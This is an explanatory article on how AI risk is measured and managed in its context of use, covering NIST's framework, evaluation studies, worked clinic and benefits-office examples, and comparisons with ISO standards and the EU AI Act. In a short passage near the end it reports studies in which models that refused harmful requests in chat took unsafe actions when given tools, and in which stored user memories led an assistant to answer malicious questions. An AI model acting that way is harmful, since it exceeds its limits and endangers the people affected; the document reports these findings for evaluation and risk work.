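# Measuring and managing the risks of generative and advanced AI in their context of use

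## Background: AI risk, measurement and the bodies that issue guidance

AI risk assessment means estimating how likely an artificial intelligence (AI) system is to cause harm, and how severe that harm would be, so that the people responsible can decide whether and how to use it. Interest in it grew quickly after 2022 as generative AI spread. These systems produce text, images, computer code or other content on request. The harm a system causes depends partly on its context of use, meaning its users, goals, tasks, resources and surroundings, so a hospital and a school that build on the same generative model may face quite different dangers. Standards bodies and governments publish guidance on how to measure this risk and what to do about it. One of the most widely used is the AI Risk Management Framework, issued in January 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST),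 a measurement agency within the Department of Commerce.

### Risk, hazard, harm and impact

In *Framing Risk* (2023), the first chapter of that framework, NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The definition, which NIST adapted from ISO 31000, a general standard on risk management, covers good consequences as well as bad ones. An impact is any consequence of an AI system, and a harm is a negative impact on a person, a community, a company, a society or the environment. Because risk managers focus mostly on harms, "risk" usually means the likelihood of a harmful event combined with its severity.

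In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm. A language model's tendency to invent drug doses is a hazard even if no one asks the model about drugs. The risk depends on how often people ask, whether someone checks the answer, and what a wrong dose would do to the patient.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to draft 40,000 replies a year to patients' questions about their medicines. One draft in 2,000 contains a small dosing error that leads to an extra appointment, costing $500. One in 400,000 contains a serious error that puts a patient in hospital, costing $200,000. The expected cost of each type of error is its likelihood multiplied by its severity.

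| Event | Expected events a year | Cost of each | Risk (expected cost a year) | Risk if a pharmacist catches 9 errors in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small dosing error | 20 | $500 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| Serious dosing error | 0.1 | $200,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The serious error is 200 times rarer than the small one but carries twice the risk. The pharmacist's check cuts both risks by 90% without changing the model. The remaining $3,000 is called the residual risk, the standard term for the risk left after an organisation has taken its precautions.

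Real cases are rarely this simple. The clinic would expect the serious error about once in ten years, so its own records would be a poor guide to how often it happens. A trial with 1,000 test questions would almost certainly not produce the error. Putting a dollar figure on an injury also treats it as a large bill and leaves out who suffers it. NIST prescribes no formula and cautions that failure to measure a risk is not evidence that the risk is high or low.

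How much risk is acceptable depends on risk tolerance, the level of risk an organisation or society is willing to bear in pursuit of its aims. Measurement alone cannot determine that level. NIST leaves it to organisations, within the laws and sector rules that apply to them, and adds that trying to eliminate every risk can waste resources better spent on the worst ones. But where severe harms are already occurring or catastrophic risks are present, NIST says developers and deployers should stop safely until they can manage the risk.

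### Models, systems and applications

A model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input, such as a question, into an output. A system is the model together with its tools, such as a search engine, its standing instructions and its safeguards, such as a filter that blocks certain requests. An application is a system that someone has set up for one task. In the example, the clinic's reply-drafter is an application, and the pharmacist is part of its context of use.

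The distinction matters because different people control each layer, and none of them sees all the layers. A model's developer often does not know what its customers will do with it. A deployer, meaning an organisation that puts the model to use, may not realise that its use carries risks the developer never considered. NIST adds that the two may measure risk differently, and that the developer may not disclose its methods. A clinic that buys a model with good published safety scores therefore still has to find out what those scores cover.

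Official definitions of an AI system are broader. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)*, a set of slides on the framework, defines an AI system as any engineered or machine-based system that operates with varying degrees of autonomy and generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition covers everything from a simple credit-scoring program to a team of AI agents.

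On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence", and recent NIST pages do so. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (Wiley, 2026) explains that the order leaves existing statutes and their definition of AI unchanged. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order defines SI by pointing to that same statutory definition. On a NIST page, the term therefore means ordinary AI and does not imply a machine that outperforms people at everything.

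### Measurement, evaluation and decision

A measurement yields a quantity, such as one small dosing error per 2,000 drafts. An evaluation uses measurements to answer questions about the system, such as whether it makes fewer errors than the nurses who used to write the replies and whether those errors are rare enough for this clinic. A management decision is a choice about what to do, such as switching the system on, keeping the pharmacist, or dropping the project. Two clinics could accept the same measurement and evaluation but decide differently because one has a pharmacist to spare or a lower tolerance for risk.

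Evaluators often use the abbreviation TEVV, for test, evaluation, verification and validation. It covers all the activities that produce evidence on whether a system meets its specification (verification) and suits its intended use (validation). The clinic's drafter, for example, might meet every requirement in its specification and still be unsuitable if patients read its drafts in a language the developer never tested.

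NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* lists four separate activities: developing metrics and methods, running evaluations, writing technical guidelines, and contributing to standards. The agency began with automated fingerprint identification in the late 1960s and has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems. Most measured accuracy and robustness, which are easier to score than effects on people. In 2024 NIST announced two programmes, the NIST GenAI Challenge and Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). ARIA directly addresses effects on people.

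A metric can mislead the people who use it to make decisions. NIST warns that it can oversimplify, that people can game it, and that it can miss differences between the groups a system affects. INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation, recommends that evaluators first settle what decision their work will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises this advice. It is sound advice for anyone with a limited budget, because a test is not worth running for a decision that none of its possible results would change.

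### Who issues guidance

**NIST** writes voluntary guidelines and frameworks, runs evaluations, and takes part in standards work. It has no power to order a company to change or withdraw an AI product.

NIST's arm for testing commercial AI is best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most of its published work. It now has a longer name, the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of NIST's page on its duties. The center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems for security flaws and covert behaviour, and is explicitly tasked with opposing what NIST calls "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American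 technology abroad. The center covers a narrower set of risks than NIST's framework, which extends to civil liberties and the environment.

*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story of 8 November carried by ABC News, reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent director. Members of Congress began asking in August why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular systems performed, according to the story. Two former officials told the reporter that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear this could influence the findings, while others think it could bring the center more prominence and money. The center published a new draft guideline on 24 November, but outsiders also need test results to check a developer's account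 of its own product.

NIST also convenes the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, a group of outside organisations that contribute expertise, data and models to its measurement research. More than 280 organisations joined the original version, announced in 2023. In May 2026 NIST renamed it, widened its aims to include innovation and adoption, and set up six task groups. One drafts text for a future standard on TEVV, and another is building a tool kit for the ARIA programme. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, foreign organisations may join but individuals may not, and NIST does not evaluate or endorse members' products through the consortium. Membership is therefore not evidence that a company's products are safe.

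The **ISO/IEC committee on AI**, formally ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, is a joint body of the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. National standards bodies send experts who negotiate texts and put them to a vote. Its standards include ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, and ISO/IEC 42001, on how an organisation should run its AI activities as a whole.

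The **European Union** adopted a law, the AI Act, in 2024. The Act bans a few uses of AI and places duties on those who provide or deploy systems for "high-risk" purposes such as hiring. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which the European Commission's AI Office enforces.

Governments also compare their testing methods through the **International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science**. AISI lists ten members: the European Union, the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Australia. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the UK's role as the network's coordinator. At a meeting in Seoul in 2026, the network presented its first guidance document, for third-party evaluators,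 who work for neither the developer nor the buyer. It covers choosing benchmarks, making results comparable, drawing out a model's full capability, and keeping records. Most of this guidance concerns models. Singapore's institute has written separately on how to test whole systems, which requires realistic test environments and measures of both the result and how the system reached it.

Several of these bodies have changed their names, and older documents carry the old ones.

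| Present name | Earlier names | When the name changed |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | US AI Safety Institute, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | June 2025, then autumn 2026 |
| NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) | May 2026 |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | December 2025 |

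The word "safety" no longer appears in any of the three names. The work has changed less than the names. For example, the consortium is restarting its earlier group on chemical and biological security, and NIST expects much of its previous work to continue.

### Guidance, standards and law

Voluntary guidance, such as NIST's framework, is advice that an organisation can follow in full, in part or not at all, and no inspector checks whether it does. A consensus standard is a text that a committee of interested parties has agreed on through a formal procedure. It is also voluntary, but buyers can write it into contracts and lawmakers can attach legal consequences to it. Binding law applies whether or not an organisation agrees with it, and a regulator or court can penalise a breach.

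Under the EU's AI Act, if a provider follows certain officially recognised standards, its system is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. The details of a test method written by a standards committee can therefore acquire legal weight in Europe. In American car safety, government researchers crash the cars, publish the data and prescribe national standards themselves, as ABC News describes. For advanced AI, the US federal government has instead relied on voluntary commitments. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor their compliance.

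The weight a document deserves also depends on its type and stage. A framework sets out a general approach for many kinds of organisation. NIST's framework has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage). Its *AI RMF Core* (2023) states that the actions under these functions are not a checklist. NIST is revising the framework, but version 1.0 is still the published text.

A profile adapts a framework to one technology, sector or setting. NIST's profile for generative AI, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, keeps the framework's definition of risk and adds risks that generative systems create or make worse. NIST may publish a concept note, a short statement of what the document would cover, before writing a profile, as it has for one on critical infrastructure.

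In November, CAISSI released NIST's guideline *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as a draft for comment, meaning a full text that the issuing body expects to change. Comments are open until 22 February 2027. "Uplift" is how much more people can do with an AI system than without it. Anyone who cites such a draft should give its date, since the final version may recommend something else.

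The least familiar type is the zero draft, which is written before a formal standards committee starts work on a text. In the presentation *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Dunietz, who heads NIST's AI standards group, explains that people in the field told NIST they needed some standards urgently and that a much wider range of experts should help write them. NIST picks a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a draft, and then submits an advanced version to an established standards process. It considered four topics and began with two, TEVV and the public documentation of datasets and models. The other two were synthetic content and the terms for parts of AI systems. A zero draft on TEVV could eventually shape how companies in many countries test their products, but it is not a standard until a committee adopts it, and the committee is free to rewrite it.

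## Context of use and why it changes the risk

The term "context of use" comes from the study of usability, and from a standard that covers all kinds of products, from software to buildings. ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2018), or ISO 9241-11, defines it as the "combination of users, goals and tasks, resources, and environment". A note to the definition lists technical, physical, social, cultural and organisational aspects of the environment. NIST (2025) adopts this definition in the glossary to its report on the ARIA pilot, and adds that context can include the ways a system interacts with, and depends on, other systems and services.

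The standard defines a user as a person who interacts with the system, including someone who only uses its output or who maintains it. A goal is an intended outcome, and a task is a set of activities for reaching that outcome, so two people can pursue the same goal through different tasks. In the clinic with the reply-drafter, the users are the staff who send the replies and the patients who read them. The goal is a correct answer about a medicine, and the pharmacist's working hours are a resource. The environment includes both the patient-record software and the habit of clearing the inbox by five o'clock.

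ISO treats usability as an outcome of use and explicitly says it is not an attribute of a product. "Harm from use" is another such outcome, and covers negative consequences for health, safety, finances or the environment, whether for the user or anyone else. Read strictly, this means that a product has no inherent level of risk. This view is a useful corrective to safety scores given to a model without considering how it is used, though it fits some risks better than others.

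### Intended purpose, misuse and other neighbouring terms

The EU AI Act uses a similar-sounding term, "intended purpose". The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines it as the use that the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. It does not require malice. If a vendor sells the reply-drafter on condition that a pharmacist checks every draft, and the clinic skips the check during flu season, the context of use has changed in a way the vendor could have foreseen, but the intended purpose stays the same.

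CEE Legal Matters, a legal trade outlet, gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids customers to filter job applications with Copilot, its general assistant, but someone at a company uses it to screen CVs anyway. The assistant's intended purpose would then have changed for that company, which can bring new legal duties.

"Use case" is looser than either term because no rule sets how broad a use case should be. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) points out that a system looks very general if its use case is "social media" and much narrower if its use case is "next-token prediction" (guessing the next fragment of text). If someone reports testing a system "for the healthcare use case", readers learn very little about what was tested.

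Engineers also use "context" to mean the text a language model processes when it produces an answer: its standing instructions, the conversation so far and any attached documents. Most of the context of use never enters that text. For example, a patient's kidney disease is part of the context of use even if nobody types it in.

### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) proposes sorting tests into three layers by how much of the setting they cover. The capability layer covers the system and its technical parts, such as its outputs, training data and filters. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, including whether it works equally well for different groups and whether people rely on it too much. The systemic impact layer covers effects on institutions, the economy and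 the natural environment.

For misinformation, a capability test can measure how often a system gets facts wrong. It takes a study of people to find out whether those errors mislead anyone, because that depends on who reads them and whether the application labels its output as synthetic. Lasting damage to public trust depends on other factors, such as whether a country has institutions that people turn to for reliable information. Evaluators can work on all these layers of evaluation at once, and the layers overlap. For example, red teaming tests a capability, but how hard the tester has to work also indicates how hard misuse would be for a malicious user.

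Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, then gathered every evaluation of generative AI they knew of up to 10 October 2023 and sorted them by harm, type of output and layer. Few evaluated human interaction or systemic impact, a shortage they called the "context gap". They suspected this was partly because the tests that companies publish with a new model mostly measure capabilities. They did not assume that their collection was complete, and it is now three years old. Researchers have since run more studies with real users, so the gap may have narrowed.

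### The argument, premise by premise

The case for testing systems in context has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system causes harm only through interaction with its setting.
2. Capability tests hold the setting fixed or leave it out.
3. Capability tests alone therefore cannot settle how large the risk is.

Safety engineers have long argued that harm comes from interactions between the parts of a system. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as an emergent property, meaning a property of the whole arrangement of people, organisations and machines, so accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. In one of the paper's examples, Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem in the 737 MAX-8 needed little further scrutiny because it had performed well in a military tanker aircraft. In the MAX-8 it had key differences that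 pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. Another example is a US healthcare model that used past spending as a stand-in for how ill patients were. Black patients spent less on care for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The error came from an inequality in society, and testing how well the model predicted spending would not have revealed it.

The researchers chose these disasters in hindsight, so the cases show how settings can cause harm but not how often. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a meeting on behalf of the US National Science Foundation, gives a more everyday example: a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. Some harms do not depend on the context of use. Training a model consumes electricity, and the people who label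 its training data may have to read disturbing material, whoever later uses the product. These harms depend on the local power grid and working conditions, which are not part of the context of use.

The claim about capability tests is true of most of them, but it doesn't have to be. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) presents U-SafeBench, a benchmark built around answers that are safe for the general population but dangerous for a particular group of users. Test designers can therefore write a setting into the questions, but the best evidence on how well a written setting stands in for a real one is discouraging.

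*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 1,298 people in the UK worked through medical scenarios as if they had encountered them at home. Participants had to name possible conditions and decide how urgently to seek care. Three groups consulted a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used its usual methods, mostly web searches and its own knowledge. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group.

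In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answers. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models simulating patients, the scores rose and were only weakly related to the human results.

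The participants were not actually ill, and the models are old by the standards of late 2026. A newer model that asks better questions might narrow the gap between its own score and its users' results. But one case in which a model scored almost perfectly while its users did poorly is enough to show that a high score does not establish the size of the risk. Capability tests are still useful, because if a thorough test shows that a model cannot perform some dangerous task, that limits the risk in every setting.

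### The *Safe for Whom?* experiment

In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the user by keeping each answer the same and changing who received it. They collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and personal finance, used language models to turn them into general questions without personal details, and selected 48 of the questions. One was how to choose between paying off debt and investing. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered the questions.

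To represent users, the researchers recruited people with postgraduate degrees who reported professional experience in healthcare or financial advice. These recruits invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability and described each by 14 factors, including income, debt, health, family situation and technical literacy. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that compounded one another. The final set had 72 profiles, three at each vulnerability level for each of eight themes.

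Another language model, OpenAI's o3, rated the safety of each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), based on the likelihood of harm, its severity and the adequacy of the answer's warnings. The context-blind rating assumed a generic user. For the context-aware rating, o3 also received the user's profile, which the model giving the advice had not received.

| Advice and model | Context-blind | Low vulnerability | Medium vulnerability | High vulnerability |
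|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-5 | 5.04 | 5.76 | 4.90 | 3.22 |
| Finance, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.62 | 5.36 | 4.36 | 2.86 |
| Finance, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.91 | 5.60 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| Health, GPT-5 | 5.08 | 5.36 | 4.54 | 3.03 |
| Health, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.98 | 5.12 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| Health, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.06 | 5.33 | 4.18 | 2.88 |

For the most vulnerable profiles, the score fell by about two points, from "safe" to "somewhat unsafe". For the least vulnerable, it rose slightly. One vulnerable profile was a 17-year-old recovering from anorexia who asked how to lose weight without a gym. The answer recommended eating less and tracking weight, which is ordinary advice for many adults but could trigger a relapse in her. Only the last line advised people with a history of disordered eating to consult a professional.

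The study's financial example is weaker. A gig worker with $3,500 of credit card debt asked what to do with a small inheritance. The answer's first suggestion was a savings account, which the researchers call financially damaging because card interest far exceeds savings interest. But its next step was to pay off high-interest debt. The harm depends on whether he reads that far or gives up because of the jargon, which a judge cannot tell from the text alone.

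The judge's instructions could also account for up to half of the two-point drop. The context-aware version allowed the judge to score highly vulnerable users one point lower than the general rules suggested, and well-resourced users one point higher. Kempermann and colleagues do not list this among their limitations. The medium-vulnerability results are cleaner because no such allowance applied to them. Health scores in that group still fell by between half a point and one point, while finance scores fell by less than 0.3. The direction of the effect is believable, at least for health advice, but its size is uncertain.

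In the second experiment, the researchers tested whether users could close the gap by describing themselves. They added one, three or five facts from a profile to each question. In one version they ranked the facts by how relevant professionals thought they were to safe advice, and in the other by how likely regular users of language models said they would be to mention them. The ranking made little difference, since the two top-five lists shared an average of 4.5 facts in health and 3.75 in finance.

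Disclosure helped more than the paper suggests when it describes the effect as minimal. For highly vulnerable users asking about money, disclosing five facts cut the gap between the two ratings from between 1.7 and 1.9 points to between 0.7 and 0.9. In health, where the gap began at more than two points, at least 1.3 points remained. Even with this disclosure, these users were less safe than the context-blind score implied.

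The researchers acknowledge other limits of the study. They did not check the judge against human experts, and three profiles per level are not a representative sample. Each test consisted of one question and one answer, whereas real users ask follow-up questions. What people say they would disclose may also differ from what they type.

*CASTLE* (2026), a benchmark on safety for students, reports that giving models structured student profiles raised the average safety scores of all six models it compares. But *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026) reports that harmless memories of a user, such as an interest in hiking, could make an assistant treat a malicious question as innocent and answer it. The same stored facts can therefore improve advice to an honest user but also make a model less likely to refuse a malicious request, so a developer who adds a memory feature has to test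 for both effects.

### Objections

For the most serious misuse, a developer may not need to know the setting. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon and hundreds of millions of people had access to it, some of them would probably be in a position to do harm, and waiting for evidence from each setting would mean waiting for a disaster. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) notes that whether a model's action is harmful may depend almost entirely on context that developers cannot see. That is a reason to study context, but also to install some safeguards before anyone can study it. The AI Act's definition of "systemic risk" also starts from capability. It covers risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, whatever their intended purpose.

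This objection holds for a small class of risks, those so severe that even a rare bad setting accounts for most of the expected harm. That severity justifies a safeguard even if no one has measured the risk. The conditions of release still matter for these risks. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) lists several that change the level of risk, including the number of users, how far the system acts on its own, and how closely the provider monitors its output. The objection is much less persuasive for medical or financial advice, where the ability that can hurt one user is the reason others want the product.

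A more practical complaint is that there are too many contexts to test. If each of the 14 factors in *Safe for Whom?* had only three possible values, there would be about 4.8 million profiles. Kempermann and colleagues concede that full coverage may be impossible and suggest starting with highly vulnerable users in high-stakes situations. That starting point seems right for the developer of a general model. The clinic has far fewer contexts to test, because it has one set of patients, one workflow and a fairly good idea of who is frail.

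A general-purpose model also has no single intended use to test against. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) observed that the draft AI Act was based on the idea that a system has an identifiable purpose, which general-purpose systems lack. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) concludes that rules aimed at the model itself may be misguided, since its many uses share no common regulatory objective. Developers also discover much of what a model can do only after training it, as *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out. These are reasons not to expect one test to certify a model for every use, but an application does have a purpose and can still be tested against it. It makes sense for developers to test what the model can do and for deployers to test what happens in their own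 setting, provided that they share their results with each other.

### One answer for a pharmacist, a patient and an automated agent

Suppose a model states that adults should take no more than 4 grams of paracetamol in 24 hours, and that some people, such as those who weigh under 50 kilograms, need a lower limit. The answer is correct and would earn full marks in a capability test. Now suppose a clinic has 10,000 patients, 200 of whom need the lower limit. The error rates below are invented, but they show how much the risk can depend on who receives the answer.

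| Who receives the answer | What happens to the exception | Patients left with the wrong limit |
|---|---|---|
| A pharmacist | Checks each patient's weight and misses 1 case in 100 | 2 |
| The patients themselves | Half of those it applies to overlook it | 100 |
| An agent that updates patient records | Drops it, because the dosing field holds a single number | 200 |

The consequences differ too. A patient who misreads the answer may be at risk for the few days of a cold, whereas a wrong entry in a record stays there and other staff will trust it. The order could change, though, since an agent that looked up each patient's weight before writing anything might do better than the pharmacist. Expertise doesn't guarantee good results either. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and worse than the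 model alone.

The agent is also hard to fit into the definition of context. ISO defines a user as a person, so the agent is not a user, although the staff who rely on its entries are. The agent belongs in the technical environment, or under the clause in NIST's glossary on interaction with other systems. An evaluator who lists only the people involved will leave it out.

An agent's mistakes can also be harder to undo. Cartagena and Teixeira note in *Mind the GAP* (2026) that people can ignore or filter harmful text, whereas a forbidden action may be irreversible once the agent takes it. A model's refusals in conversation are a poor guide to its actions. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues gave five open-weight models matching requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, both as plain chat and with software tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52%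 of the harmful requests it refused in chat led to an unsafe action when it had tools. The wording also differed between the two versions, so the tools may not explain the whole difference, and the models were smaller than the leading commercial ones. Safety reminders in the standing instructions lowered the rate in all five models, but the highest rate was still 39%. Before letting an agent edit its records, the clinic would need to test the agent on copies of real records, with the tools and instructions it would use, and check what it wrote in them.

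## Risk management frameworks: how they require context to be recorded and acted on

Whether anyone runs such a test depends on who has the job of describing the setting and what they must do with the description. Risk management frameworks assign that job. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework divides its four functions (Govern, Map, Measure and Manage) into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory is a sentence or two describing an outcome, such as "Organizational risk tolerances are determined and documented."

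Govern comes first and continues throughout. NIST expects most users to move on to Map and then to Measure or Manage, but they may perform the functions in any order and return to earlier ones as they learn more.

Suppose a public benefits office wants a chatbot on its website to answer questions about rent assistance. It would buy the chatbot from a vendor and supply its own rules as reference material. The figures in this example are also hypothetical, but the subcategories are NIST's.

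### Govern: who is responsible

Most of Govern concerns the organisation as a whole. The office sets up a process for deciding how much scrutiny a system needs, based on the office's risk tolerance (Govern 1.3), and keeps an inventory of its AI systems (1.6). Senior leaders take responsibility for decisions about risk (2.3), so the deputy director will have to sign off on the chatbot. The office also defines who oversees such systems (3.2), plans for what to do if the vendor's service fails (6.2), and decides how to retire a system safely (1.7). It therefore has a named decision-maker and a general policy on acceptable risk when it starts Map.

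### Map: what the setting is

Under Map 1.1, an organization records the context in which its system will be used: the intended purpose, the laws that apply, the places where people will use the system, the types of users and their expectations, and the assumptions behind all of this. The office writes that many visitors use a phone, some face eviction within days, about a fifth prefer Vietnamese to English, and callers to its telephone line wait 50 minutes on average. It includes the waiting time because a visitor who doubts an answer has no quick way to check it.

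Under Map 3.3, the office limits the chatbot to explaining the rules, so it will not tell visitors whether they qualify. Map 5.1 calls for estimating the likelihood and magnitude of each impact, using evidence such as past uses in similar settings, public incident reports and feedback from outside the team. The office worries most that an answer will mislead eligible people into thinking the assistance is not for them, so that they never apply. For its risk tolerance (Map 1.5), it decides that no more than 2% of answers in either language may mislead people in this way.

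NIST expects an organisation to know enough by the end of Map to make a first decision on whether to go ahead. The office could stop here if, for example, a clearer application form would answer most of the questions. It goes ahead, and the people measuring the risks receive a ranked list of them, the 2% limit and the description of the users.

### Measure: what the evidence is

Under Measure 1.1, the office chooses metrics for risks, starting with the most significant, and documents any risk it will not or cannot measure. Measure 2.3 calls for results from conditions similar to the deployment setting, so the office takes its test questions from records of telephone calls. Under Measure 1.3, people who did not build the system help assess it, so two bilingual caseworkers mark 1,000 answers in each language.

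They find the fault in 10 English answers (1%) and 50 Vietnamese answers (5%). NIST also wants performance assessments to include measures of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the English version, roughly the range of true error rates compatible with the result, is 0.5% to 1.8%, so that version meets the limit. If the office had tested 100 questions and found one error, the estimate would still have been 1%, but the interval would have extended above 5%.

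The office cannot measure how many people give up after reading a wrong answer, because they leave no record. It documents this gap, since a manager who saw only the 1% might otherwise assume that the harm was small. Measure 3.2 covers ways to track risks that lack a good metric, so the office could ask new applicants whether the chatbot had ever discouraged them from applying, although this would miss everyone who never came back.

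### Manage: what to do about it

Under Manage 1.1, an organization decides whether the system achieves its purpose and should go ahead. Manage 1.3 lists four possible responses to a high-priority risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. The office accepts the remaining risk in English but avoids the risk in Vietnamese by sending those visitors to a bilingual caseworker until the vendor can lower the error rate. A contract that made the vendor pay for errors would transfer the financial risk, but the family would still be short on rent.

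Manage 1.4 covers documenting the residual risk for users, so the page warns visitors that the chatbot can be wrong and advises them to apply if in doubt. Under Manage 2.1, the office considers alternatives that do not use AI, and under Manage 2.4, it names someone who can switch the chatbot off if the results are inconsistent with its intended use. The office then feeds what it learns from monitoring back into the Map function.

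### The same chatbot in a different job

A year later, a manager proposes that the chatbot read applications and recommend whether to approve them. Suppose the error rate is still 1%. On the website, the chatbot gives 40,000 answers a year, and 400 have the fault. If one in 20 readers of those faulty answers gives up, 20 families lose out. In the new role, the same rate would produce 120 wrong recommendations to refuse among 12,000 eligible applicants. If busy caseworkers follow them all and three-quarters of the families never appeal, 90 families lose out.

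The earlier test doesn't support the 1% figure for this job anyway, because it covered answers to questions, and the chatbot would now be judging payslips and tenancy agreements. Measure 2.3 therefore calls for a new test on past applications. The office also needs a new tolerance, because a wrong refusal does more damage than a misleading answer. If it chose 0.1%, it would need to test about 3,000 applications from eligible people, with no wrong refusals, to be 95% confident of meeting that tolerance. A single wrong refusal would raise the number to about 4,700.

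Until the office has that evidence, it should keep the website version running and reject the new use. But NIST's framework is voluntary, so the office does not have to do this.

### The pending revision

The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), released in July, directs NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. In March, NIST (2026) presented slides that list a revised framework as future work, and its website later described the revision as in progress. No revised version had appeared by early December 2026.

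The passages most exposed are Govern 3, on workforce diversity, and Map 1.2, which calls for demographic diversity and broad expertise among the people who establish the context. Without those passages, the benefits office would still have good reason to include a Vietnamese speaker, but a less careful office would lose the reminder.

### Other frameworks compared

| Framework | Who must act | How context enters | What is enforceable |
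|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Organisations that choose to use it | Records of purpose, users, setting and tolerance | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to it |
| ISO/IEC 23894 and 42005 | Organisations that choose to use them | Risk criteria, and an assessment of effects on people | Nothing, unless a law or contract refers to them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that want a certificate | Laws, interested parties and aims that affect the whole organisation | An auditor can refuse or withdraw the certificate |
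| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Regulators can order changes and impose fines once the duty applies |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models that sign it | Ways in which a model could cause severe harm | The underlying duties in the Act |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies | The decision that the output feeds into | Agencies must stop using non-compliant systems or issue a waiver |

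The ISO/IEC standards resemble NIST's approach. ISO/IEC 23894 applies the general risk standard, ISO 31000, to AI. An organisation sets the scope, context and risk criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats each risk. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on assessing whom a particular system could affect, including people who never use it, and how. Both are guidance, so no one can certify an organisation against them.

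ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run its AI activities. An outside auditor can certify compliance. The auditor checks that the organisation has and follows a process for assessing risk, but does not measure how often its chatbot makes errors. The benefits office could therefore hold a valid certificate while its chatbot gives poor advice in Vietnamese.

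### The EU AI Act

Article 9 of the AI Act legally requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, they must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights from the intended use, evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, and take account of data from monitoring after sale. Before release, they must test the system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they defined in advance to suit its intended purpose. They must also consider the deployer's likely training, the likely context of use, and effects on children and other vulnerable groups.

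The duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through development, design or technical information. It doesn't cover a 50-minute telephone queue, even though the queue makes a wrong answer more harmful. Article 27 of the Act fills part of this gap by requiring public bodies that deploy most kinds of high-risk systems to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use, including which groups are likely to be harmed.

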